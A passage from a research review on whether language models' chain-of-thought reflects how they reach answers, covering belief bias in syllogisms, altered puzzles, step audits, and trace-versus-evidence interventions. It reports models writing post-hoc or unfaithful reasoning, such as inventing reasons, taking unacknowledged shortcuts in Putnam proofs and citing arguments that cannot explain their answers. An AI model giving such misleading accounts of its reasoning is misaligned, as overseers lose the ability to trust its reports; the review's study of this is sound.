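That 14-point gap varies widely between datasets. Averaged across the 11 models, it was only about 4 points on CounterLogic (76% against 71%) but 27 points on a set of classical syllogisms (96% against 68%). On those syllogisms, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.9% to 28.0%, while the two reasoning models barely changed. o3-mini scored 89.7% whether or not the conclusion was believable, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6% and 97.6%. The other four datasets had no labels for believability, so Joishy and colleagues used the models' own judgements. In one of these datasets, about 15 conclusions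 conflicted with what the models judged true for every one that agreed with it. The syllogisms give the cleanest evidence, and the reasoning models showed little of the bias on them.

The gap also covers only valid arguments. A model that is reluctant to accept unbelievable conclusions loses points on these, but the same reluctance would earn it points on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. To measure the bias itself, Joishy and colleagues compared how often models answered "yes" to each kind of conclusion, regardless of validity:

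bias = P(yes | believable) − P(yes | unbelievable)

The difference was mostly positive and often large. In another comparison, meaningless strings such as "nsjf" replaced the nouns in syllogisms. Accuracy was highest with believable content, lower with the strings and lowest with unbelievable content, so stored knowledge helped the models when it agreed with the logic and hurt them when it did not.

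### Negation and depth

The gap exceeded 30 points in disjunctive syllogism and destructive dilemma, two forms that involve negation. A disjunctive syllogism has the form "p or q; not p; so q", as in "either no pines are trees or all cats are dogs; some pines are trees; so all cats are dogs". The model has to rule out the first option and then accept the second, which is absurd. Forms without negation, such as modus ponens ("if p then q; p; so q"), showed little or no gap.

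The failure looks concentrated in a few of the nine forms, although Joishy and colleagues call it universal. If two forms had gaps above 30 points and the average gap on the same items was about 4, the combined results for the other seven must have slightly favoured unbelievable conclusions.

Longer arguments did not widen the gap much. Joishy and colleagues lengthened a problem by replacing "if p then q" with a series such as "if p then x; if x then q", but they always chose true statements for the added steps. Their result shows that models can handle one conflict with known facts in a longer argument, but it does not show whether they can handle a series of absurd intermediate conclusions.

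### Asking about the conflict first

Joishy and colleagues suspected that the models could do the logic but couldn't suppress memorised facts. Their remedy, Flag and Reason, takes two turns. In the first, the model answers yes or no to whether the conclusion is factually correct. In the second, which is part of the same conversation, the model receives the argument and judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

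The method halved the average gap, from 14 points to 7, and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 99.8%. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1% across all the syllogisms, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 89.4% to 85.8% on CounterLogic.

The benefit disappeared when both requests appeared in a single prompt. Joishy and colleagues think a separate turn helps the model keep memorised facts apart from the rules of the task. Jeripity Venkata, however, found that models follow a document less after giving their own answer. The results may differ because the document and the earlier answer in that test gave competing answers to the same question, whereas in Flag and Reason the model can say that a conclusion is false and then that it follows from the premises, without contradicting itself.

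### Newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest that stored knowledge still affects reasoning, though the effect can be small. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia article introductions. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, using rules to keep each text coherent, so that casualty figures still added up and events stayed in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of nine models, scored 95.7% on the real texts and 92.3% on the invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points.

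Invented names prevent a model from relying on memorised facts, but they create little direct conflict with those facts. To create conflict, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, which left familiar names attached to false facts. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became wholly fictitious. This pattern would be expected if memorised facts about the remaining names interfere.

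Only 1.0–3.2% of the models' errors on the fully invented texts matched the answer in the real article. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that plain recall is not the main cause of the errors. Their conclusion is convincing for invented texts, but these contain few familiar names to prompt the memorised answer. The rate might well be higher in half-replaced texts, where the conflict is greatest.

Longer reasoning raised accuracy, but models still did better on familiar texts. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, scored 15.0 points higher than a related model that does not on real texts and 12.6 points higher on invented ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between real and invented texts was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, but this increase was not statistically significant.

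*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it. It found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but turning on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Joishy and colleagues similarly found almost no belief bias in the reasoning models they tested on syllogisms.

### Changed rules in familiar problems

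Reasoning training looks less helpful when a changed problem resembles one that a model has often seen. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite test problems to include a false rule, such as a new order of operations, and counted a response as correct only if it applied that rule. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

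Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite rather than reason. Some of the drop must have other causes, since an unfamiliar rule also makes a problem harder. The result also cannot show that reinforcement learning made the models less flexible, because there are no scores on the rewritten problems from before that training. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the items and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so bad items can explain only a little of the drop.

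One of the published examples is less clear than those figures suggest. The model had to find the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0, doing addition and subtraction before multiplication. The expected answer is 3, because the numerator becomes 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2. The model gave the ordinary answer, 1, but a careful reader might also get 1 by treating "3x" as a single term.

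Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by running some models with thinking switched on and off. They altered 84 competition problems and wrote 80 variants of famous puzzles, often making the answer trivial. In the original Fibonacci rabbit problem, for example, a pair of rabbits breeds month after month, but one variant makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes.

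Jang and colleagues wanted to distinguish responses that misread the altered condition from those that recognised it but failed to follow it. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the opening paragraphs of each response recognised the condition, then calculated accuracy among the responses that passed.

| Model | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on | Altered AIME problems, thinking off | Altered AIME problems, thinking on |
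|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 24.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% | 58.6% | 50.5% |

Thinking badly hurt the performance of the two Qwen models. It hurt Claude's performance only on the puzzles, where it hurt Gemini's little or not at all. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, stopping Qwen3-32B's thinking at 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy from 33.3% to 53.7%, but on the original problems it lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 31.1%. Length alone does not explain the harm, since o4-mini did better on the altered problems with medium or high reasoning effort than with low.

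Some of the answer keys are wrong. One problem asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and its key accepts x = −1, which makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the least value of a + b, but b can be any number above 1, so there is no least value. A model that noticed either fault would be marked wrong. There are only 34 altered AIME problems, so a few such errors matter, and the puzzle results are more persuasive.

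These results may be consistent with the ones on syllogisms. A syllogism about felines has no well-known solution for a model to repeat, and the models had instructions to ignore the facts. The rabbit puzzle, however, closely resembles a problem whose solution appears in many textbooks, and a user who writes "permanently infertile" might conceivably have made a mistake.

### When the chain drops the premise

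In several of these failures, a reader can see where the model drops the premise by comparing its reasoning with the question. One of Chen and colleagues' problems states that a number's divisors are counted by adding certain terms, whereas the real rule multiplies them. For 12, the stated rule gives (2 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 5. The model factorised 12 correctly, then wrote (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6. Despite the error, the chain may well accurately record how the model reached 6.

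Some of the traces that Jang and colleagues collected also explain the change. In the rabbit puzzle, a model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile", and used the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another model was told that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem and treated the statement as a typo. A user who reads such a trace can tell the model that the condition was intended. Jang and colleagues tested three hints of this kind on the altered AIME problems. The best hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 33.3% to 45.3%, so the model still answered more than half of them incorrectly.

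Reading only the start of a trace is not enough, because a model can restate the unusual condition correctly there and stop using it pages later. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of the traces with the solutions to the original and the altered problem. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

Other chains contain a logical-sounding reason that obscures the influence of memory. Joishy and colleagues gave a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 this problem: if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes; some aircraft are not planes; are there any cars that aren't vehicles? The answer is yes, because the second statement rules out the "if" part of the first. The model came close to this in its chain, where it wrote that the condition for all aircraft being planes was not met. It then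 wrote that facts about aircraft have no bearing on how cars are classified, and answered "no". When Joishy and colleagues swapped "cars" and "vehicles", which made the conclusion the true statement that some vehicles aren't cars, the model answered "yes". The reason in the chain would apply equally to both versions, so it cannot explain why the answers differ.

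## Audits of the written steps: missing premises, skipped steps and right answers from wrong chains

Reading one chain closely can reveal a reason that does not fit its answer, as in the example about cars and vehicles. Audits extend this close reading to whole sets of chains. Researchers compare each written step with a known proof, or have people mark the steps by hand, and then check whether the chain and the answer agree. They sometimes find a sound chain before a wrong answer, but more often they find a faulty chain before a right one, which suggests that something besides the written argument produced the answer. That could be the context, memory or luck, and researchers cannot tell which from the audit alone.

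### Proofs about invented categories

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a question generator called PrOntoQA so that software could mark chains step by step. The generator first creates a series of nested categories, such as cats, carnivores and mammals, and gives some of them properties. It then places a named individual in one category and moves up the series for a set number of steps. Every step applies the same rule, modus ponens:

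from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a), conclude g(a)

If every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. The question is equally likely to ask whether the last conclusion is true or whether its negation is true, so guessing scores 50%. Extra sentences make it harder to find the answer by a shortcut.

The statements about categories can be true, false ("all mammals are cats") or about invented categories ("every wumpus is a vumpus"). A model has no memorised facts about invented categories. The sentences follow a simple grammar, so the software can translate a model's chain back into logic and check each step. Suppose the context includes the rules that cats are carnivores, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals, and the model must decide whether Fae the cat is herbivorous.

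| Kind of step | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid and useful | Fae is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous. So Fae is not herbivorous. |
| Valid, but skips a link | Fae is a cat. So Fae is not herbivorous. |
| Valid, but misleading | Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are mammals. So Fae is a mammal. |
| Invalid | Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a cat. |

Saparov and He tested several GPT-3 models in September 2022, and only the strongest, an InstructGPT model, did better than chance. On the hardest problems with invented categories, which needed five steps, 93.2% of that model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. It skipped a link in 2.4% of steps, although none of the worked examples in the prompt skipped any. When the context listed the facts in the reverse of the order the proof needed, its accuracy on these problems fell to chance.

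The model mainly went wrong by choosing a misleading branch. For example, it would correctly conclude that Fae is a mammal, continue from there, and never get back to the question. The longer it stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return. A high share of valid steps is therefore weak evidence that the whole proof succeeds.

True categories helped a great deal. With them, accuracy did not fall as the number of steps rose from three to five, and Saparov and He think the model used its background knowledge to skip some steps. Memory helped the model reach the right answer but made its written chain less complete. False categories were only slightly harder than invented ones, so conflict with known facts did less harm here than in the syllogisms that Joishy and colleagues tested.

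Later models have nearly solved these problems. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) tested models from December 2023 to June 2025 on up to 300 PrOntoQA problems with false categories, distracting sentences and one to three steps. It also measured how many correct answers came with every fact and rule the proof required.

| Model, with a plain prompt | Correct answers | Correct answers with every required step |
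|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 100% |

About two-fifths of Llama's correct answers lacked at least one required step. The 2025 models omitted almost no steps, but three-step problems are easy for them, and a model may write a complete proof that it didn't use to reach its answer. OpenAI hides o3's raw reasoning trace, so o3's score applies only to the explanation that users see.

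### Wrong chains with right answers

In the latest version of *Towards Faithful Chain-of-Thought*, retitled *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) marked 50 chains from Llama 3.1 8B by hand on each dataset. On PrOntoQA, 17 of the 50 chains were wrong but ended in the right answer. On ProofWriter, an older set of puzzles in which a model applies if-then rules to a list of facts, 7 of the 50 were.

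Many of the faulty chains omitted a statement that the proof needed. One puzzle required the fact "Gary is quiet" and the rule that round, quiet things are not blue. The chain left out both, although the question stated them. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can retrieve such statements from the question when it writes the answer, even if the chain omitted them.

If they are right, the answer uses the context but the chain does not. The model would pass a test of context-following, but its chain would still be unfaithful because it omits what determined the answer. The reverse happens when a model reasons from a document and then answers from memory.

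### How many of the right answers are luck?

A wrong chain can also end in the right answer by chance, especially when there are few possible answers. PrOntoQA has two, true and false. Of Llama 3.1 8B's 23 wrong chains on PrOntoQA, 17 ended in the right answer. Guessing would give 11 or 12 on average, and 17 or more about 1.7% of the time. The excess of five or six is therefore probably real, but most of the 17 could be luck.

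*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) includes prompts for two versions of ProofWriter. The closed-world version has the options true and false, and the open-world version adds a third for statements that the facts do not settle. Li and colleagues' prompts offer true, false and unknown. Guessing should therefore give the right answer for a third of the 36 wrong chains, or 12, but only 7 ended correctly. These cases provide no evidence that Llama 3.1 8B was recovering missing statements from the question.

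The results for older models are stronger. Li and colleagues also marked 50 chains per dataset from Llama 2 13B. In a separate test of 100 short problems per dataset, they counted the chains from Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B that lacked information the proof needed. The last column below assumes that a guessing model picks each option equally often.

| Model and problems | Fault in the chain | Faulty chains | Right answers | Expected from guessing |
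|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PrOntoQA | Wrong | 23 | 17 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ProofWriter | Wrong | 36 | 7 | 12 |
| Llama 2 13B, PrOntoQA | Wrong | 27 | 19 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, ProofWriter | Wrong | 32 | 23 | 10.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, two-step PrOntoQA | Incomplete | 55 | 42 | 27.5 |
| Mistral 7B, two-step PrOntoQA | Incomplete | 61 | 41 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, one-step ProofWriter | Incomplete | 62 | 43 | 20.7 |
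| Mistral 7B, one-step ProofWriter | Incomplete | 43 | 30 | 14.3 |

Luck cannot easily explain the results in the last four rows. The ProofWriter figures are less certain than they look, because a model that favours one option will score above one third if that option is often correct. PrOntoQA avoids this problem by making "true" and "false" equally likely to be the correct answer.

Having two options doesn't guarantee many lucky answers either. WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions, also has two options per question, but only 6 of Llama 2 13B's 27 wrong chains on it ended in the correct answer. The model presumably followed the others to the wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, none of its 39 wrong chains ended in the correct answer.

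Some of the excess may come from strict marking. One of Li and colleagues' prompts includes a worked example in which vumpuses are numpuses and every numpus is rainy. The example chain goes from "Polly is a vumpus" to "Vumpuses are rainy" and concludes that Polly is rainy. The feedback in the prompt marks the chain as wrong because "Vumpuses are rainy" is not in the context, although it follows from two statements in the context. Saparov and He's system would count the step as valid in a broad sense. A model that wrote this chain would not need to retrieve anything else from the question, because the chain already contains the answer.

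### Tracing the missing statements

Li and colleagues' evidence that the answer draws on the question comes from gradient attribution, which estimates how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. They used a method called integrated gradients. It adds up, over 20 small steps, how strongly the probability of an output token responds to the numbers that represent an input token. They set negative values to zero and divided the rest by the largest, which gives each input token x a score S(x, y) between 0 and 1 for its effect on output token y. The average attribution effect of one passage X on another passage Y is then:

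AAE(X, Y) = (1 / (|X| · |Y|)) · Σ S(x, y), summed over every x in X and y in Y

Here |X| and |Y| are the numbers of tokens in the two passages. If X is "Gary is quiet" and Y is the answer, a high value means the answer is sensitive to that statement.

Li and colleagues ranked the statements in each question by their effect on the answer. When an incomplete chain preceded a right answer, the statements missing from the chain appeared near the top of the ranking more often than across all chains or in a random selection. This pattern fits their explanation, but a statement might also rank highly because it shares words with the question, such as a rule about blue things when the question is whether Gary is blue. Deleting the statement and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test.

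Their remedy, QUIRE, returns the missing statements to the model. It takes the three statements with the largest effect on the answer, adds them to the prompt as hints and has the model write three new chains. A vote based on information gain then selects the answer. Information gain is the standard measure of how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

IG(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain.

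With Gemma 2 9B, QUIRE raised accuracy on PrOntoQA from 77.0% with an ordinary chain to 92.5%, but on ProofWriter both methods scored 65.0%. Self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer, scored only 31.0% on ProofWriter, so QUIRE's large lead over it there does not show an improvement over an ordinary chain. Removing the recalled statements cut QUIRE's ProofWriter accuracy to 27.5%, so they mattered more there than the vote did.

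The new chains also resembled the reference proofs more closely, which Li and colleagues treat as an improvement in faithfulness. In an earlier version of the method, they scored faithfulness by averaging this resemblance over the questions the model answered correctly, and they told human raters to prefer the chain closer to the reference. Resemblance to a correct proof shows that a chain is better reasoning, but not that the model used it, since a model given hints that make it write "Gary is quiet" could still answer directly from the question.

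### Bad steps in longer reasoning

Right answers from faulty chains also appear in tasks that depend less on guessing. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had two people check each of 2,044 steps, drawn from 437 chains by ten models, against the supplied text. A step failed if it contradicted the text or made a claim that did not follow from it. Among chains with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the chains came from cases on which automated judges had disagreed.

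Luck explains little of this result. The share was 47.3% on exam questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and 51.6% on questions about Wikipedia passages, most of which require the model to supply a name or other short answer. Memory is a more plausible explanation for the Wikipedia questions. The most common error there, at 46.2%, was a claim that the passages did not support. This category includes facts brought in from outside, but also inventions and overextended inferences, so it is unknown how many of these claims came from memory.

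Pham and colleagues call a step "context-faithful" if it passes their check, and they distinguish this from whether the step reports the model's actual reasoning. If the model took its answer from a remembered fact but its chain cited a passage instead, the chain would be unfaithful even if the passage supported every step.

Errors are harder to interpret in the long traces of reasoning models, which often try an idea and drop it. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6% of wrong steps in such traces have no link to the final answer, 14.4% lead to a wrong answer and 6.0% feed into a right one. *ReasoningFlow* takes the weak link between errors and wrong answers as a sign of unfaithfulness. That seems too harsh on abandoned ideas, since a trace may accurately record a failed attempt and then a better one. The 6.0% are more suspicious, because the written argument relies on the error and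 the answer is still right.

### Harmless omissions

Many skipped steps don't mislead the reader. People skip steps when they explain their reasoning, and a reader can get from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is not herbivorous" by looking up one link in the context. Models can often fill such gaps too. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), removing steps from a chain supplied to the model lowered accuracy by only about 2% on average, though the small model Ministral 3B lost 15%.

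An omitted step is harmless if a reader can restore it and the remaining steps then lead to the answer. If the chain about Gary had included the rule about round, quiet things and left out only that Gary is quiet, a reader could have supplied that fact and accepted the argument. A chain misleads readers about how well supported the answer is when its stated reasons cannot lead to that answer, or when it describes work the model did not do.

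A model may skip a link in a proof because it remembers the fact, as Saparov and He think happened with true categories. The shortened proof is valid, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the model took the link from the context or from memory. If the document had changed that fact, the same habit could produce a wrong answer.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Written reasons can also mislead when every step looks plausible. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of ordinary questions whose answers must be opposite, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. They supplied no document, so the models had to recall the facts.

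One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents and incorrectly answered "no" again. Either argument might persuade a reader who saw only one. The model answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the second.

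Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions: accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and the correct answer to the question with lower accuracy went against that lean. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.54% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

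More thinking did not always reduce unfaithful reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its thinking budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, but sometimes invented reasons to answer "yes" or "no" with the larger one.

The lowest rates may reflect flaws in the questions. Removing ambiguous pairs reduced the range across models from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.49%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. So few pairs can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result, but they could account for all of DeepSeek R1's.

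Reversing a question might also change which facts the model recalls, which would explain the errors without post-hoc reasoning. If the model recalls one release date for a film in the first response and another in the second, each chain could be an accurate account of how it reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the errors favour one answer across groups of similar questions. They also report that in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument but kept its facts the same. The 18% is weak evidence, since a language model sorted the pairs and its labels for changed arguments agreed poorly with those of human readers. The bias towards one answer is more persuasive, but it is measured across groups of responses and cannot show that any particular chain is unfaithful.

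### Shortcuts in mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined proofs, where a gap is easier to identify. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American mathematics competition, excluding problems with easily guessed answers. They searched the correct responses for steps that were plainly illogical, mattered to the argument and went unacknowledged. A language model screened the steps, and a person reviewed those it flagged.

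In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for n = 1, then tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the chain contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step that ruled out these values invalid.

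Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took such shortcuts in 18.8% of its correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues reran the affected problems twice each and found shortcuts in 17 of the 26 new responses, or 65%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 18.8% because it includes wrong answers. Only 13 of the new responses were correct, and 5 of those, or 38%, contained a shortcut. Shortcuts seem to recur on the same problems, but 13 responses are weak evidence that they recur in correct answers.

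The measured rate also depends on the judge. When the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the screening, it flagged 34.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers when that model answered without extended thinking, and 22.8% when it answered with it. The rate was 9.9% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 27.8% for its ordinary one. Under both judges, reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developer.

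Some of the models can recite old Putnam problems, so a memorised answer could explain why a model reaches the right result through a bad proof. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Human reviewers confirmed 14 of the 17 shortcuts flagged by the screening, so memorised answers cannot be the only cause.

Memory may play a larger part in silent corrections like the one in Barez and colleagues' triangle example. Arcuschin and colleagues found such corrections in at most about 2% of correct responses to older mathematics and science tests, and they attribute them mainly to questions that the models had probably seen in training. In a problem about a basket of bananas, GPT-4o wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero, and later used y = 2 × 70 = 140. It may have remembered the solution or written the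 first equation carelessly, and the chain would look the same either way.

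## Interventions on the chain and the evidence: which one the answer depends on

Reading a chain cannot show that it mattered. A model that settled on "Italy" before writing anything could produce the same sentences about the Eiffel Tower as a model that needed them to find the answer. Researchers can tell these models apart by changing the chain and asking for the answer again. The question Q, the context X and the weights θ stay the same, while an altered chain C′ replaces the original chain C:

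compare p_θ(A | Q, X, C) with p_θ(A | Q, X, C′)

Researchers can alter part of the chain and leave the evidence unchanged. If the answer then changes by more than chance, the alteration caused the change, because nothing else differed. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the altered part. Researchers can also keep the chain and change the evidence, which shows whether the answer follows the new evidence or the chain written from the old evidence.

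### Four ways to alter a chain

Most later studies build on the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question.

| Change to the chain | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
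| Cut it short and ask for the answer | Whether the model had already settled on the answer | Varied greatly by task |
| Insert a mistake and let the model write the rest | Whether the answer follows the written steps | Varied greatly by task |
| Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |
| Replace it with dots | Whether extra computation is enough to help | No gain in accuracy |

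In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67%. Here the answer depended on the chain, even though the question still said 24%.

Removing the chain changed more than 60% of answers on algebra problems like this one, but fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Inserting mistakes into the chain gave almost the same ranking of tasks.

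The model's reliance on its chain had little to do with how much the chain improved its accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. Reliance may depend more on the model's accuracy without a chain, which was 28% on algebra but 96% on the easiest science questions, where the model hardly needed one. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their chains on most tasks.

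### When the trace and the evidence disagree

A system may reason from a document, receive a corrected version, and then answer with the old reasoning still in its prompt. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested whether the answer follows the old reasoning or the corrected document.

One of the researchers' questions involves the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. They made a second version of the original passage with a different birthplace. The model wrote a reasoning trace from each version, and the researchers then paired each trace with each version of the passage.

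| Evidence shown at answer time | With the trace from the original passage | With the trace from the edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | Both support the original birthplace | The passage supports the original birthplace, the trace the edited one |
| Edited passage | The passage supports the edited birthplace, the trace the original one | Both support the edited birthplace |

When the passage and the trace disagree, the answer shows which one the model followed. Li and colleagues built pairs for this test from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from more than one passage. They kept a pair only if a separate model found the intended answer in each version and each trace stated its own answer but not the other.

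They collected answers in two ways. In continuation, they placed the trace after the evidence, in the model's own thinking section, and the model went straight on to its answer. In a separate call, they switched thinking off and sent a new message containing the question, the trace and the evidence, in that order. In the Fallon example, the small model Gemma4-E4B wrote its trace from the edited passage and then received the original. It repeated the edited birthplace in continuation but gave the original one in a separate call.

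The table shows how often three models followed the current evidence in such conflicts, and how many percentage points the trace added to accuracy when it agreed with the evidence.

| Model and questions | Gain from trace, continuation | Gain from trace, separate call | Followed evidence, continuation | Followed evidence, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
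| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

All six models tested in continuation repeated the outdated conclusion in most conflicts (65.6–87.0%). Larger models followed the evidence only a little more often. On the HotpotQA pairs shared by four Qwen3 models, the smallest did so 8.7% of the time and the largest 21.4%.

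### Gaining from a trace without deferring to it

A trace can raise accuracy because it has already picked out the relevant facts and combined them. This helps whether the model continues from the trace or receives it in a separate call, as long as the evidence has not changed. Deferring to the trace means following it even when the evidence contradicts it, so a model can benefit from a trace without deferring to it.

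A test that only deleted the trace would therefore not show the difference between the two methods. For GPT-OSS-20B on HotpotQA, the trace added 4.7 points in both, although the model followed the evidence more than three times as often in the separate call. Those gains could not differ much, because the model already answered about 92% of the questions correctly without a trace. But the pattern held when Li and colleagues added irrelevant passages, which made the trace much more useful. On MuSiQue, the trace then added 38.1 points in continuation and 36.5 in a separate call, while GPT-OSS-20B followed the evidence in 7.0% and 41.3% of conflicts, respectively.

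Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the order of the text. Continuation puts the trace last, while the separate call puts the evidence last. When Li and colleagues put the trace last in the separate call too, Gemma4-E4B followed the evidence 36.4 points less often on HotpotQA, and Qwen3-14B 31.3 points less. Across both sets of questions, this change alone closed 60–91% of the gap for these two models. Their apparent preference for their own reasoning is therefore largely a tendency to follow whichever text comes last. Telling the models that the trace was their own earlier work did not make them rely on it more.

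Order explains less of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate fell by only 7.2 points on HotpotQA and 20.3 on MuSiQue. The rest of the gap must come from placing the trace in the thinking section or from the different instructions, which the experiment changed at the same time.

Memory seems to have a smaller effect. If the model has memorised the relevant fact, that memory supports the original answer, whether that answer is in the passage or in the trace. In a separate call on HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B followed the passage 84.4% of the time when only the trace had been edited, and 71.7% of the time when only the passage had been edited. Memory may account for this difference of about 13 points, although some edited passages may still have hinted at the original answer.

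### The last line of the trace

A model's answer can depend heavily on the last line of its reasoning trace and hardly at all on the steps before it. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only that line left accuracy within 2.0 points of its level with the full trace, while removing it lowered accuracy by 2.9–8.5 points. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Four Qwen3 models then gave that title as their answer in 27.5–41.8% of cases, even though all the evidence was in the context.

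Instructing Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the evidence did not make it less likely to follow the outdated trace, which it did in 73.6% of HotpotQA conflicts with the instruction and 72.2% without it. When the model reasoned afresh from the current evidence, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts.

### Removing one step at a time

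Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual steps in 16 models, including commercial ones. They deleted one sentence from a finished chain, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer. They call the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer the chain's necessity, N. Its sufficiency, S, is the share of sentences that lead the model back to its original answer when it sees only that sentence and the question. The two combine into one score:

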